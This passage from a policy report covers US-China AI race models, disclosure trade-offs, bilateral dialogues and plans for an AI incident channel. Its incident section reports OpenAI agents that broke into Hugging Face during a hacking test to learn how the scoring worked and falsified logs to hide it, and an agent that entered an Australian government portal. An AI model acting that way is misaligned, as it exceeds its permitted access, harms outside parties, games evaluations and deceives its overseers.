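In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck. If kᵢ and kⱼ are the scores of two states, the probability that state i wins is

exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)]

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52 per cent of the time at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6 and 88 per cent at m = 20.

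Disclosure has different effects when luck also helps decide who wins. Two states that discover they are close in capability gain only a slightly better chance of winning by cutting corners, so they cut fewer. A state that discovers it is far behind stops taking risks it would have taken in the hope that its rival was also weak. In the researchers' main example, with enmity of 0.9, it is more dangerous for states to know both capabilities than only their own when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that.

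The missile race of the 1950s fits the second pattern. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States built fast. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. Their historical cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because a handful of chosen examples can fit many theories.

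Whether disclosure helps therefore depends on how decisive a small lead is, how much each side would hate to lose, and how close the two sides are. American officials currently have to judge how decisive a small lead is without a way to measure it. Chinese companies have kept matching the levels American companies reached some months earlier, which suggests that small leads have not settled much so far. But if AI systems took over most AI research, a lead of a few months might become permanent. An official who expects that soon should worry more about telling two close rivals that they are close.

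AI may also be more dangerous than the basic model allows. In that model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but AI companies run risky tests long before anyone has won. When the model is changed so that the loser's tests can also cause harm, both sides invest less in safety, whatever they know. This is because each side carries the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

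### How people behave in a race

Real people may not calculate like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online as rival technology companies. They recruited 471 people and included 338 in the main analysis.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. An Unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a Safe choice. After five rounds, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending in each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had always played Unsafe could then lose everything she had earned, with a probability of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on her group. That probability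 fell in proportion to the number of Safe choices she had made.

The data did not support the researchers' preregistered predictions. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent played Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent. Their general taste for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added a group facing a maximum risk of 10 per cent, and the paper is inconsistent about how often this group played Unsafe. According to the caption of the main chart, it did so less often than the others, but the discussion and the regression estimates indicate that it did so more often.

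The findings that gave the paper its title came from exploratory analysis, which is better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them. The strongest pattern was imitation. In the simpler regressions, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if her opponent had just chosen it. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, the one in front was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out a player's first-round choice. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

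Every player could see her rival's choices, progress and accumulated risk throughout, so the experiment did not test whether hiding any of these would have made people safer. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could harm both countries. Still, players' imitation of their rivals suggests that learning of a rival's recklessness can make others reckless too, and that a government with a good safety record has a reason to make it visible.

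### Seeing a rival stop

Knowing how strong a rival's AI is differs from knowing whether the rival has stopped improving it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms improve a technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on the more advanced firm and never falls while that firm keeps improving the technology. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and the profits continue. Fudenberg and Koh note that the firms could also represent countries such as the United States and China.

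If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time another step would raise profits by a smaller percentage than the disaster rate. A firm can safely stop at that point because its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too.

In one of the paper's examples, the disaster rate starts at λ₀ and grows at rate κ. Profits depend on the value of the technology, which grows at rate β, and on a rivalry term γ, which measures how much a lead increases a firm's share. The latest stopping time is (1/κ) × ln[(β + γ/2)/λ₀]. With κ = 0.4, β = 0.3, λ₀ = 0.2 and γ = 1, this is about 3.5, compared with about 1.0 without rivalry (γ = 0). The disaster rate when the firms stop is 0.8 per unit of time with rivalry and 0.3 without, so competition adds danger even when the firms can see everything.

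Delay in learning that a rival has stopped makes this worse. Until its rival notices, a firm that stops loses profits while the rival pulls ahead, and the danger continues. If news travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With faster news both firms eventually stop, but each wants to stop second, so each waits for proof that the other has stopped. Shortening the delay reduces the expected overshoot roughly in proportion.

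Better monitoring does not always help at first. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that each suspect their rival will never stop. When trust is low, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can discourage early stopping, because a firm now loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first. Still faster detection makes early stopping possible again. A government that slightly improves its monitoring may therefore be disappointed, but it should not conclude that monitoring is useless.

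*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that models a choice between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, describes two situations in which proof of a pause has opposite effects. In the first, called trust, both countries would rather pause together than race, and only suspicion keeps them racing, so proof of a pause helps. In the second, called subversion, the leader fears a disaster so much that it pauses even if its rival does not, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake. Proof of the leader's pause would then confirm to the laggard that it has that chance. An official should therefore find out how a rival would respond to a pause before offering to prove one.

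### Bluffing and inspection

Governments also hide facts because they expect to bargain. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asks why countries fight when war is costly and there should therefore be a settlement that both sides prefer. Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If A would win 70 per cent of the time, it expects 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting and B expects 30 − 10 = 20. Any settlement that gives A between 60 and 80 is better for both than war. But if B believes that A would win only 40 per cent of the time, B expects 50 from fighting and will offer A no more than 50, so A would rather fight.

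A could try to prevent the war by revealing its strength. However, a weak country would also claim to be strong to get better terms, so B has reason to doubt A, and A may fear that showing B its weapons would help B counter them. Later research that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite found similar incentives in arms races. According to one of these studies, states prefer to keep their capabilities private to get better bargains, even when this makes war more likely.

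Chinese negotiators who report having few chips would face the same problem, because the Americans could not tell whether they were admitting a weakness or hiding a strength. The best answer is evidence that a bluffer could not produce, such as the release of a strong open-weight model, which a weak laboratory would not have. Without inspections, it is much harder to prove that there is no secret data centre or unreported training run.

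Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is keeping an agreement, but not so much that it threatens that country's security. If no method does both, the two sides will not reach an agreement, even one that would benefit them both. In one of their cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the government had reason to fear that inspectors looking for banned weapons would learn things useful for an attack. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

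An inspector who counts the chips in a Chinese data centre would also learn its address and how it gets its electricity. An inspector who examines an American training run might learn how to copy the model. Negotiators can limit what inspections reveal by asking for the narrowest measurement that answers their question. To check a limit on large training runs, for example, they may need to know that a site has fewer than a certain number of advanced chips, but not who supplied them.

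### The case for withholding

The best American argument for secrecy concerns safety as well as advantage. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is further ahead can be more cautious. An American official can reason that each training method that reaches a Chinese company shrinks the American lead and leaves American laboratories less time for testing. Some information also loses its value when it spreads, such as the exact tests a government uses to find dangerous hacking skills. Finally, disclosure cannot be undone, whereas a government can publish a secret later.

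This argument is strong for training methods and the weights of closed models. It is much weaker for a warning about an accident or a way of checking whether a model deceives its users, because neither does much to help a Chinese laboratory overtake an American one. A disaster in China could also harm Americans. The argument further assumes that American companies would use a longer lead to work on safety. A lead would not oblige them to, and they might use it to win customers or build the next model sooner.

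American opponents of a pause make a related claim. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Even if that is right, it is not an argument against reporting accidents, which a laboratory can do without slowing its work.

China's strongest argument against disclosure is that the weaker side has more to lose from it. If a Chinese company reveals that it depends on one kind of foreign chip, US officials learn where a new export control would hurt most. Revealing strength can also do harm, as DeepSeek found when its success brought accusations of evading export controls. A Chinese official could add that secrecy sometimes keeps the peace. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had six by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues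 credit this secrecy with avoiding a race despite considerable hostility between South Africa's government and both superpowers.

The main reply is that Washington will make an estimate whether or not Beijing helps. Estimates of Huawei's chip output already differ by a factor of four, and cautious American planners will prepare for the highest. The missile race grew out of an exaggerated estimate of this kind. South Africa is also a poor precedent. Its rivals did not realize how far it had got, but anyone can test China's open-weight models and see that they are close to the frontier.

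The Chinese argument is currently stronger for chip counts, however, because Washington has not promised to keep such figures out of export enforcement. Beijing has a weaker case for hiding accidents, which reveal little about China's chip supply, and Washington's case for hiding them is also weak.

### Applying the tests

An official can put five questions to any piece of information before sharing it or asking for it.

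1. What would the recipient do differently? If the answer is nothing, the exchange may still build goodwill, but it is not worth much risk.
2. Does the information describe strength or conduct? News about strength can start a race between close rivals. News that a rival has stopped, or has taken a precaution, is more often reassuring, though a laggard may exploit it.
3. Would it make the recipient more capable?
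4. Could the recipient use it to attack the sender, impose sanctions or drive a harder bargain?
5. Can the recipient check it without learning much else?

The third question matters most for training methods. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models the effects of giving developers cheaper compute. If making a system more powerful also makes it much harder to keep safe, helping the weaker developer brings the rivals closer together and encourages both to cut corners. A free training method would probably have a similar effect. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when countries use risky technologies, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the country behind does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so helping it catch up could bring the danger forward.

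A leader can also trade know-how for a laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the international agency that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects for weapons, describes a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. According to Jensen and colleagues, the leader has an incentive to offer this only if it is far enough ahead. The United States and China may be too close in capability for that, so the decisions in the table treat this kind of trade as an exception.

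| Information | Likely effect on the race | What it could expose | Can the recipient check it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident report | Small, and it may stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack | A flaw that others could exploit | Partly, from effects on its own networks | Share quickly; hold back details of the flaw until the operator has fixed it |
| Safety method | Makes caution cheaper for both sides | Sometimes a way around the safeguard, or a technique that also improves the model | Yes, by trying it | Publish, except for parts that help attackers or raise capability |
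| Capability score | Calming if one side is far behind or small leads do not last; dangerous if the two are close and a small lead would be decisive | Little for a released model, much more for an unreleased one | Yes for open-weight models; closed ones require supervised access | Publish for released models; for unreleased ones, tell the other government only that a model has passed an agreed danger level |
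| Chip count | Can correct an exaggerated estimate, or reveal that the rival is close | Suppliers, sites and dependence on foreign chips | Partly, from electricity use and procurement records | Exchange broad ranges, and only after a binding limit on their use in enforcement |
| Training method | Narrows the gap and may lead both sides to cut corners | The developer's commercial advantage | Yes, by using it | Withhold, unless the recipient gives up a dangerous project in return and the sender can verify this |

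## Choosing who talks and about what

Once an official decides that a fact is worth sharing, someone has to take it to a person who will believe it and can act on it. A promise to warn the other country about accidents needs a minister's backing. Researchers are better placed to try out a method for catching a model that deceives its users, and having a minister present may only make them cautious. Americans and Chinese have held regular talks on AI in several formats since 2019, so we can compare what each format has achieved.

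### What each kind of talk can deliver

Only officials can commit a government, for example by promising that Washington will keep Chinese chip counts away from export investigators. But official delegates follow instructions that several ministries have approved, and they have to consult their governments before answering unexpected questions. Official talks also tend to stop when a leader loses interest or an election changes the government.

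Semi-official talks let officials hear an idea before they have to take a position on it. Participants usually keep them quiet, so outsiders have little evidence of what the talks achieve. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice during 2023. These meetings came close to the semi-official format. The American, British and Chinese governments knew of them but did not run them. Unlike most diplomats, company staff know how a laboratory tests a model before release.

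Unofficial talks suit slow work that ministers don't have time for, such as finding out whether a word means the same thing in two countries. They also work well for sharing safety methods, but not chip counts, because scholars cannot promise how their government will use the numbers.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI at their November 2023 meeting in Woodside, California. The delegations met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American team arrived with high hopes but was soon disappointed. The Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Beijing naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

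The two governments' statements at the time support much of this. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side said it had objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI industry. Each delegation came with a complaint that the other did not want to discuss, and no second round followed.

Americans from the same administration disagree about what the Chinese delegates were thinking. Sullivan believes they found extreme risks abstract, because Chinese companies were putting AI to practical use and cared less about AGI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts this. He says Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that the heads of China's top laboratories have openly complained of too little compute. If Sullivan is right, a second meeting needed to explain the danger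 better, whereas Remler's account implies that the Chinese side already understood it and was bargaining. Some people in Beijing certainly understood the danger, since senior Chinese scientists had signed a statement about it there two months earlier, but the Foreign Ministry led the delegation.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the sentence. It was easier to agree on than anything discussed in Geneva because American policy already required a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and the sentence involved neither inspections nor chips. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal", proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

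People often describe the statement as stronger than it is. The Los Angeles Times reported that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) described a signed agreement that only a human could launch a nuclear strike. The presidents signed nothing, and the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A program that scans radar for missiles and advises a general would not breach it, although a false alarm from that program could still start a war.

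### The revival in 2026

Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but recalls that they did not seem interested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos changed that in spring 2026. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI, though its form and formality were "yet to be determined". Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, still saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks on governing AI.

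Beijing announced an AI dialogue after the visit. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University thought the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework". DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments, was more cautious, calling the promise of the new channels uncertain.

Each side then accused the other of using fear of AI as a trick. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed existential fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. Chinese officials and state-backed media described warnings by Anthropic's chief executive as fearmongering to help the United States. Just before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Trump wrote about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China agreed. Khaleej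 Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported this alongside Xi's call, at the White House, for AI to remain under human control.

Trade negotiators did the preparatory work. Their teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September and had candid exchanges on AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry later said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, his counterpart in the trade talks, would also lead the AI dialogue. The ministry said they had already held a first session, Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported.

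Both men have direct access to their presidents, which the diplomats in Geneva lacked. The arrangement also gives the Chinese side an obvious place to raise export controls, so the subject need not take over a safety meeting as it did in 2024. But negotiators who handle tariffs, chips and AI together can trade concessions on one for concessions on another, so a tariff dispute could delay an accident warning system that both countries want.

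### Two texts of one agreement

The White House published its account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own on Saturday. The table compares the lines on AI from both accounts, as ChinaTechNews quoted them in English.

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
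|---|---|---|
| Status | "The two countries established" | "The two sides agree[d] on the establishment of" |
| Name | "the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

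The texts are close enough to show that negotiators worked from a common draft. Where they differ, each government wrote what suited it.

The White House described the dialogue as already existing, while the State Council recorded an agreement to set it up. The Chinese Commerce Ministry's statement about a first session supports the American wording, but news reports have described the November talks as the first.

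The date matters more. An exchange on 15 October would have satisfied "by November" in the American text but not "in November" in the Chinese text. One on 25 November would satisfy the Chinese text, but a strict reader of the American text could call it late. The Commerce Ministry added a third version, "before the end of November", and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a "next round" in November. Nobody is likely to quarrel over a fortnight, but negotiators who left this much room in a date could leave more in a phrase such as "serious incident".

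The two names come from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", which he says makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported. This politely avoided both adopting the name and contradicting the president. The difference is harmless while everyone knows the two terms mean the same thing. But if a later American official took "super intelligence" in its older sense of a superhuman machine, the warning line would cover almost nothing.

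Both texts also leave out who will attend, how often they will meet, and what they will publish. Agreeing to "exchange views" commits neither side to giving the other any particular fact.

Small changes between successive texts can be informative too. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship built on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the phrase was "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Chinese diplomats have long asked for mutual respect, so the Chinese side probably got that word added. An analyst who compares only the two governments' September texts would miss the change, because those texts agree.

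Two days after the texts appeared, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI governance and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role. Bessent had named more specific subjects, including autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state groups. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported both statements. Bessent's second subject is close to the one Graylin recommended after visiting Shanghai.

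### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's account, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi called for better coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. The account does not mention military decisions.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on that subject. The Straits Times quoted two versions of the agreement from that interview. In the first, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign, which no country is likely to leave to a machine.

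VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. More than a week later, Udinmwen's (2026) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Requiring only that a human be involved would not prevent this, since a commander could meet that requirement by approving every suggestion in two seconds.

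| Meeting | What both governments published | What only one side has said |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | That officials met and exchanged views on AI | That the Chinese delegates dismissed runaway AI as academic (attendees' accounts) |
| Lima, November 2024 | That humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing that adds to the sentence |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue, the incident channel and another exchange around November | That both leaders would say "super intelligence" (White House); that a first session had taken place (Chinese Commerce Ministry) |
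| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing on military decisions | That humans must be involved in them (Bessent) |

Bessent was probably reporting a real conversation, since Beijing had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons and the idea fits Xi's public language. But an official should not rely on the understanding until the Chinese government has put it in writing.

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. On 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. By 28 November there was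 no clear public sign that Bessent and He had held a separate session. The Korea Times had thought the September promise probably referred to the presidents' own meeting, and if so, both sides kept it. If the promise meant a working session that included testers, there is no public evidence that one took place.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies, which the United States is hosting in December at Trump's Doral resort near Miami. In May, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) listed it as the last of four likely meetings between the presidents that year. Plans for discussing AI there remain unclear. The two countries' trade truce, extended by two months from 10 November, runs out in January, so Bessent and He may have little time for anything else.

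### Brookings, Tsinghua and a shared glossary

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay by Yaqi Li, reports twelve rounds and delegations of nearly 40 experts. The talks continued through the pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private, funded the talks.

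Their most concrete product is a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security. The two institutions published it in August 2024 and last updated it in January 2026. It keeps the definitions separate, so a reader can see what a colleague on the other side is likely to mean by a term.

The two governments' own definitions of an autonomous weapon show why that is worth the trouble.

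| Source | What counts as an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|
| Pentagon directive, 2023 | A weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator |
| Chinese paper for United Nations weapons talks, 2018 | A lethal weapon that works without human control throughout its task, that nobody can stop once it has started, that kills indiscriminately, and that can learn to do more than people expected |

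A drone that picks its own target but whose operator can call it back would be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition but not under the Chinese paper's. If the two presidents promised to ban autonomous weapons, the American army would have to give up that drone while the Chinese army could keep it, and both governments would believe they had kept their word. Bessent's phrase about humans being "involved" has the same weakness.

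### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together more computer scientists than foreign policy experts. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, convenes the dialogues. Five sessions have taken place since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Besides Andrew Yao, participants have included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

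In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval. They should not seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm. They should not be able to mislead their makers about whether they could cross the other four lines.

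The later statements dealt increasingly with enforcement. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called for agreements on emergency preparedness and for developers to demonstrate that their systems are safe. In Shanghai in July 2025, they discussed evidence that models can deceive their developers and asked governments to set red lines that outsiders can verify.

These statements are less precise than they seem. The Beijing statement draws a line at cyberattacks that cause serious harm, but it gives no figure for serious harm. It is therefore unclear whether an OpenAI agent crossed that line in June 2026, when, according to ChinaTechNews, it gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. The statement was still useful, because when American and Chinese officials asked in 2026 which dangers to discuss, scientists from both countries had already agreed on a list.

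### Objections to talking

Critics say that such talks stall, and after the Geneva talks more than two years did pass before the governments held another official dialogue on AI. Li replies that the unofficial talks grew during the same period. He contrasts them with climate cooperation, which relied on presidents and their envoys and shrank during Trump's first term. The unofficial AI talks survived because private foundations paid for them, so no president could cancel them by losing interest. But talks that governments don't pay for can also continue for years without changing anything. A better reply to the critics is that the official talks stalled only partly, because the Lima meeting came six months after the Geneva talks.

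A related American complaint is that Beijing bargains well in such talks. According to the Los Angeles Times, Washington came to believe that it had conceded too much over China's entry to the World Trade Organization and in cybersecurity talks under President Obama, and China could again use the claim that it is behind to win better terms. That is a good reason not to offer chips in exchange for China's attendance, but not to refuse to discuss accident warnings, which require no concession on trade.

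Others suspect that the talks serve intelligence gathering. Li acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a Chinese co-author is giving his own analysis or his government's. The China AI Safety and Development Association, for example, includes bodies with direct government ties. But Li also urges Americans to treat unofficial talks as "intelligence, not concession", and a Chinese security officer who read that would feel justified in his own suspicions. Both sides do learn about each other at these meetings, as intended. The organiser's job is to keep participants to things they would be willing to publish. Delegates should answer questions about how a laboratory decides that a model is unsafe, but not about how it trains its models.

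The hardest objection to answer is that unofficial talks never reach policymakers. Li, who supports the talks, says that in Washington the researchers who attend them have little contact with the think tanks that brief Congress. There is no established way for the glossary's definitions to reach the American standards institute. In China the researchers are closer to officials, which gives them more influence and makes foreigners trust them less.

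Li proposes three remedies: liaisons between the dialogues and each country's standards bodies, more government hiring from among the participants, and regular briefings for officials. His example of hiring is Jade Leung, who left an Oxford research centre, worked at OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the British government's AI institute. Her career shows that such hiring is possible in Britain, but not that it happens in Washington or Beijing. Colin Kahl moved from government into policy research. He had been the Pentagon's top policy official, and in April 2024, a month before the Geneva talks, he co-wrote a Brookings paper on preparing for an official AI dialogue. Another Brookings discussion covered the new dialogue in October 2026, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

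Events since Li wrote give mixed evidence. He doubted that an official framework would appear under Trump, and one did within the year. Scholars had spent years discussing the subjects Bessent listed. But alarm over Mythos and a convenient trade negotiation brought the governments together, and no public evidence shows a minister taking a line from a scholars' statement. Unofficial talks probably influence what officials say once they have decided to talk, but have little influence on whether they do.

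### Organising a dialogue

The host determines who can come. Beijing's reported travel warnings may keep Chinese entrepreneurs away from American venues, and many American officials cannot easily accept a Chinese institute's hospitality. Alternating between the two countries works for scholars, but company staff and former officials may find a third country easier. Singapore can serve as one. Its 2025 conference on AI safety research produced a document with 88 signatories, including Chinese researchers, from 11 countries.

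If either government funded the talks, the other side would wonder who set the agenda. Private foundations avoid that problem, but most of those active in this field are Western and already committed to AI safety, so Chinese participants may still see the talks as a Western project. The two sides can address this cheaply by splitting the costs, with each paying for its own travel and the host paying for the room. The organiser should also publish the list of funders before anybody asks.

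Organisers should invite people in pairs from each country, one who knows how laboratories test models and one who can get an appointment with a minister the following week. The Geneva talks had authority but too little technical knowledge on the Chinese side, while the scientists' dialogues have the expertise but lack authority. It helps to invite the same people again, because much of the value lies in knowing whom to call. Organisers should also check the legal position, including the US Entity List and China's 2023 counter-espionage law. The Chinese law covers documents and data related to national security, so even a careless slide could get someone into trouble.

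A good agenda starts with dangers that neither government hopes to exploit. Werbach points out that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws, also have military or intelligence value, so neither country is likely to give them up. Accidents and terrorists' use of AI are easier subjects. Questions should be narrow enough to answer in writing before the talks. If the question is "How should humans control military AI?", each side will give a speech. It is better to describe a case in which a program recommends a strike and an officer has ten seconds to approve it, and to ask each side whether a human made that decision.

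Unofficial participants speak more freely if nobody will quote them by name, so their talks usually need to publish only a short joint summary. Official delegations should agree on a text in both languages before anyone leaves, with a calendar date for the next meeting and a definition of any word that carries an obligation. The White House and the State Council could have avoided giving three versions of the November timing by writing "between 16 and 27 November".

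A failing dialogue usually shows warning signs. Delegations become more junior or lose their technical members. Speakers read out positions already on their ministry's website. Export controls take over a session about something else. The two sides' summaries differ more and more, or the only result of a meeting is an agreement to hold another. One of these signs may mean nothing, but two or three in a row are a reason to change the format or stop funding it. The new bilateral dialogue already shows one in its September texts, and it will show a second if the presidents leave Miami without a date for a working session.

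## Setting up a channel for AI incidents

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel, but by late November neither had explained publicly how it would work. The Chinese government's list of summit results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has one sentence on the channel. On 10 November Bessent added only that warnings should be prompt, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. His account of the Shenzhen meeting in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* gave no further details.

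Neither government has said who will staff the channel, what should trigger a warning, what a warning must disclose or what the recipient should do next. Officials may have settled more in private. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count.

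### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers around the world store and share AI models and data. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills.

| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 5 |
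| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, publish reports | 46 |

METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. METR concluded that the agents probably attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

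If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have known about the intrusion for at least four days before OpenAI knew that it was responsible, and Washington could not have warned anyone during that time. The channel therefore has to carry questions from the victim's government as well as warnings from the operator's. The falsified logs also show that an honest operator's first account may be wrong. A Chinese investigator would have been unlikely to guess that hundreds of programs had attacked a company to find out how a test was marked.

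In a smaller case in June, an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian government portal, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, during internal training and evaluation, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed records about individual patients. The incident did not require an emergency call, but a foreign government would still want to know that an AI system had entered its health service.

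### What earlier hotlines achieved

The Soviet Union and the United States set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly diplomatic messages travelled. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes how the Soviet embassy in Washington had relied on a telegraph messenger who might be delayed on the way. The hotline was a teleprinter link on which each leader wrote in his own language, so neither could misread fear in the other's voice. Operators exchanged test messages every hour. In 1971 the two governments agreed to use the hotline to tell each other about nuclear accidents.

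The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, handled more routine business. Their staff worked around the clock, sending notices of missile launches and, later, of changes to weapons limited by arms treaties. The two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the 2010 New START treaty by early 2023. Russia then stopped sending the treaty notices but said it would continue to announce launches of long-range missiles.

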